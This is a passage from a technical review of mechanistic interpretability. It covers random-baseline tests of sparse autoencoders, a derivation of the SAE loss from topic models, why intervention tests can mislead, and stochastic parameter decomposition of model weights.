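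The soft-frozen results are less surprising than they look, because a soft-frozen SAE can still learn a good deal about the model. Among 74,000 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space, the closest to any given feature would have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it. Training can move that direction far enough to raise the similarity to about 0.68. The fully frozen SAEs are a stricter control. Trained SAEs were clearly better than these at reconstruction and editing, but their probing scores were almost the same, so probing is a weak test of whether an SAE has learned the model's features.

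The researchers also trained SAEs on simulated activations with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent, as the frequency argument predicts.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) applies the same idea to agreement between seeds. It reports that when compute was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries remained within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.

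### Reading a dictionary as a summary of the corpus

If dictionaries can reflect text so strongly, they may be best suited to describing it. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, derive the SAE loss from a statistical model of documents. They start from Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a standard method that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. To generate each word, the method draws a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic.

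Girrbach and Akata replace the words with vectors. A document's embedding $x$ is now a sum of many small contributions, each from one topic, plus random noise. They assume that every contribution from a topic points in the same direction and that the total strengths of different topics are independent. The embedding is then

$$x = \sum_k a_k d_k + \varepsilon$$

where $d_k$ is the direction of topic $k$ and $a_k \ge 0$ is its total strength. Suppose the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension, and large total strengths are exponentially less likely than small ones, at rate $\beta$. The most probable strengths for a given embedding are those that minimise

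$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_k a_k d_k \Big\rVert_2^2 + \beta \sum_k a_k$$

Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives the usual SAE loss without the decoder's constant, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$. The sparsity penalty thus amounts to assuming that documents contain little of most topics. A similar argument with a fixed limit on the number of topics gives TopK SAEs.

The derivation assumes that a parameter is large to identify the strengths with the document's topic mixture, but later sets it to 1 to obtain the penalty. The conclusion doesn't depend heavily on this inconsistency, because assuming an independent exponential distribution for each strength leads directly to the same loss.

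Neither derivation refers to what a model does with the embedding. If we read the dictionary as a topic model, it should change with the corpus, and a latent for a template repeated in chat logs would correctly describe those logs. This reading also fits the random-weights experiment, since a topic model needs only embeddings that preserve differences between texts.

Girrbach and Akata use SAEs to compare the themes of four large image collections and to trace changes in Japanese woodblock prints over time. They also conclude that latents are themes and not directions suitable for controlling a model. The derivation doesn't establish this, because if a model represents its input as a sparse sum of features, the same equation describes those features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at controlling a model's output, which would be hard to explain if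 none of their latents corresponded to features the model uses.

### What an intervention adds

To find out whether a direction matters to the model, researchers can change it and measure the effect on the output. The editing scores for the random dictionaries come from a test of this kind. In one example, the model has learned that Paris is in France. The researchers run the SAE on the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", then replace some of the Paris latents' values with the Tokyo ones. They train a mask to choose which set of latents, $S$, to replace. The reconstruction changes by

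$$\sum_{i \in S} \big(f_i(\text{Tokyo}) - f_i(\text{Paris})\big)\, d_i$$

The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still predicts that people there speak French. Success is good evidence that the combined change affects how the model represents the city's country. A description score can't provide such evidence. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, from the claim that a feature is present in the activations to the claim that it explains the computation, and say the stronger claims need interventions.

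But the edit doesn't show that any of the latents is one of the model's own units. Dictionaries with frozen random directions still scored around 0.6, because a mask can combine many directions into a useful change. Even a single latent can work by partly overlapping with a feature. If the cosine similarity between their directions is 0.5, adding the latent at strength 10 adds 5 along the feature's direction and about 8.7 perpendicular to it.

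An intervention can also change something that plays no part in the model's usual computation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) shows that an edit can have the intended effect and still support a false explanation. Suppose direction $u$ differs between Paris and Tokyo but has no effect on later layers, while direction $v$ affects the output but is normally zero for both cities:

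| | Along $u$ | Along $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 |
| Tokyo | −1 | 0 |
| Paris, after copying Tokyo's value along $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | −1 |

The edit turns a difference in $u$ into a change in $v$, so the output changes even though the model doesn't normally use $v$ for either city. A text artefact could pass an intervention test in this way. The risk is greater when researchers choose latents by their effect on the output, as they do with the trained mask.

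Adding a latent's direction may have different effects on different kinds of text, because later layers respond to the whole activation. A direction that changes the country in short factual sentences might do nothing in a travel diary, or might affect its style. To check, researchers would have to repeat the edit on different kinds of text, keep its size within the latent's normal range, and compare it with random directions of the same size. Labels can also fail on unfamiliar text, but that is a separate problem, because adding a direction doesn't depend on whether the latent would have fired there.

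### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, which determine everything the model can compute. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Dan Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, divides the weights into components that add up to the original network. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, then runs the network with only a fixed number of them. Training adjusts the components so that this reduced network gives the same output as the original, and favours simple components that involve few layers.

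The method needs a lot of memory because every component is as large as the network. It is also sensitive to the number of components allowed per input, and gradients can be poor estimates of importance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address all three problems. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

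Each part responds to one direction of the incoming activation, $V_c$, and writes its result along another, $U_c$. A small network predicts the part's importance $g_c(x)$ for each input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the part by

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 stays intact, one with importance 0.4 keeps between 40% and 100% of its size, and one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. The output must stay nearly the same throughout, while a penalty keeps importance low. A part can therefore have low importance only if the model can do without it on that input.

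This would help with the example of points on a circle. The model's weights compute $2x + y$ and contain no information about the arcs, so they would not lead the method to create a part for each arc.

The stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks, including two on which the earlier method struggled. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a successor to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The successor searches for the combination of changes that damages the output most, whereas the stochastic method shrinks parts at random. The resulting parts were about as interpretable as the latents of transcoders, SAE-like networks that predict a layer's output from its input, and showed less feature splitting. The researchers also used the parts to manually edit how the model predicts emotions.

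Neither the stochastic method nor its successor can test every combination of changes, so some parts rated unimportant could still matter in combinations not tested during training.

Parameter decomposition also depends on the text, because it measures importance on the inputs in its training set. Suppose researchers decompose a model that can write code, but use only court opinions. The parts must still add up to the model's full weights, so the method can't lose the weights for code as an SAE can lose a rare feature. But if the court opinions never require those weights, all their parts can have an importance of zero, and the loss doesn't determine how to divide them. The researchers also group parts that tend to be active together into larger components, so two mechanisms that always act together in the corpus could end up as one.

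The 67-million-parameter model was a favourable case because the researchers had trained it on the Pile, which covers many kinds of text. For a chat model, they would need to include conversations with harmful requests in order to separate the weights behind refusal from the rest.
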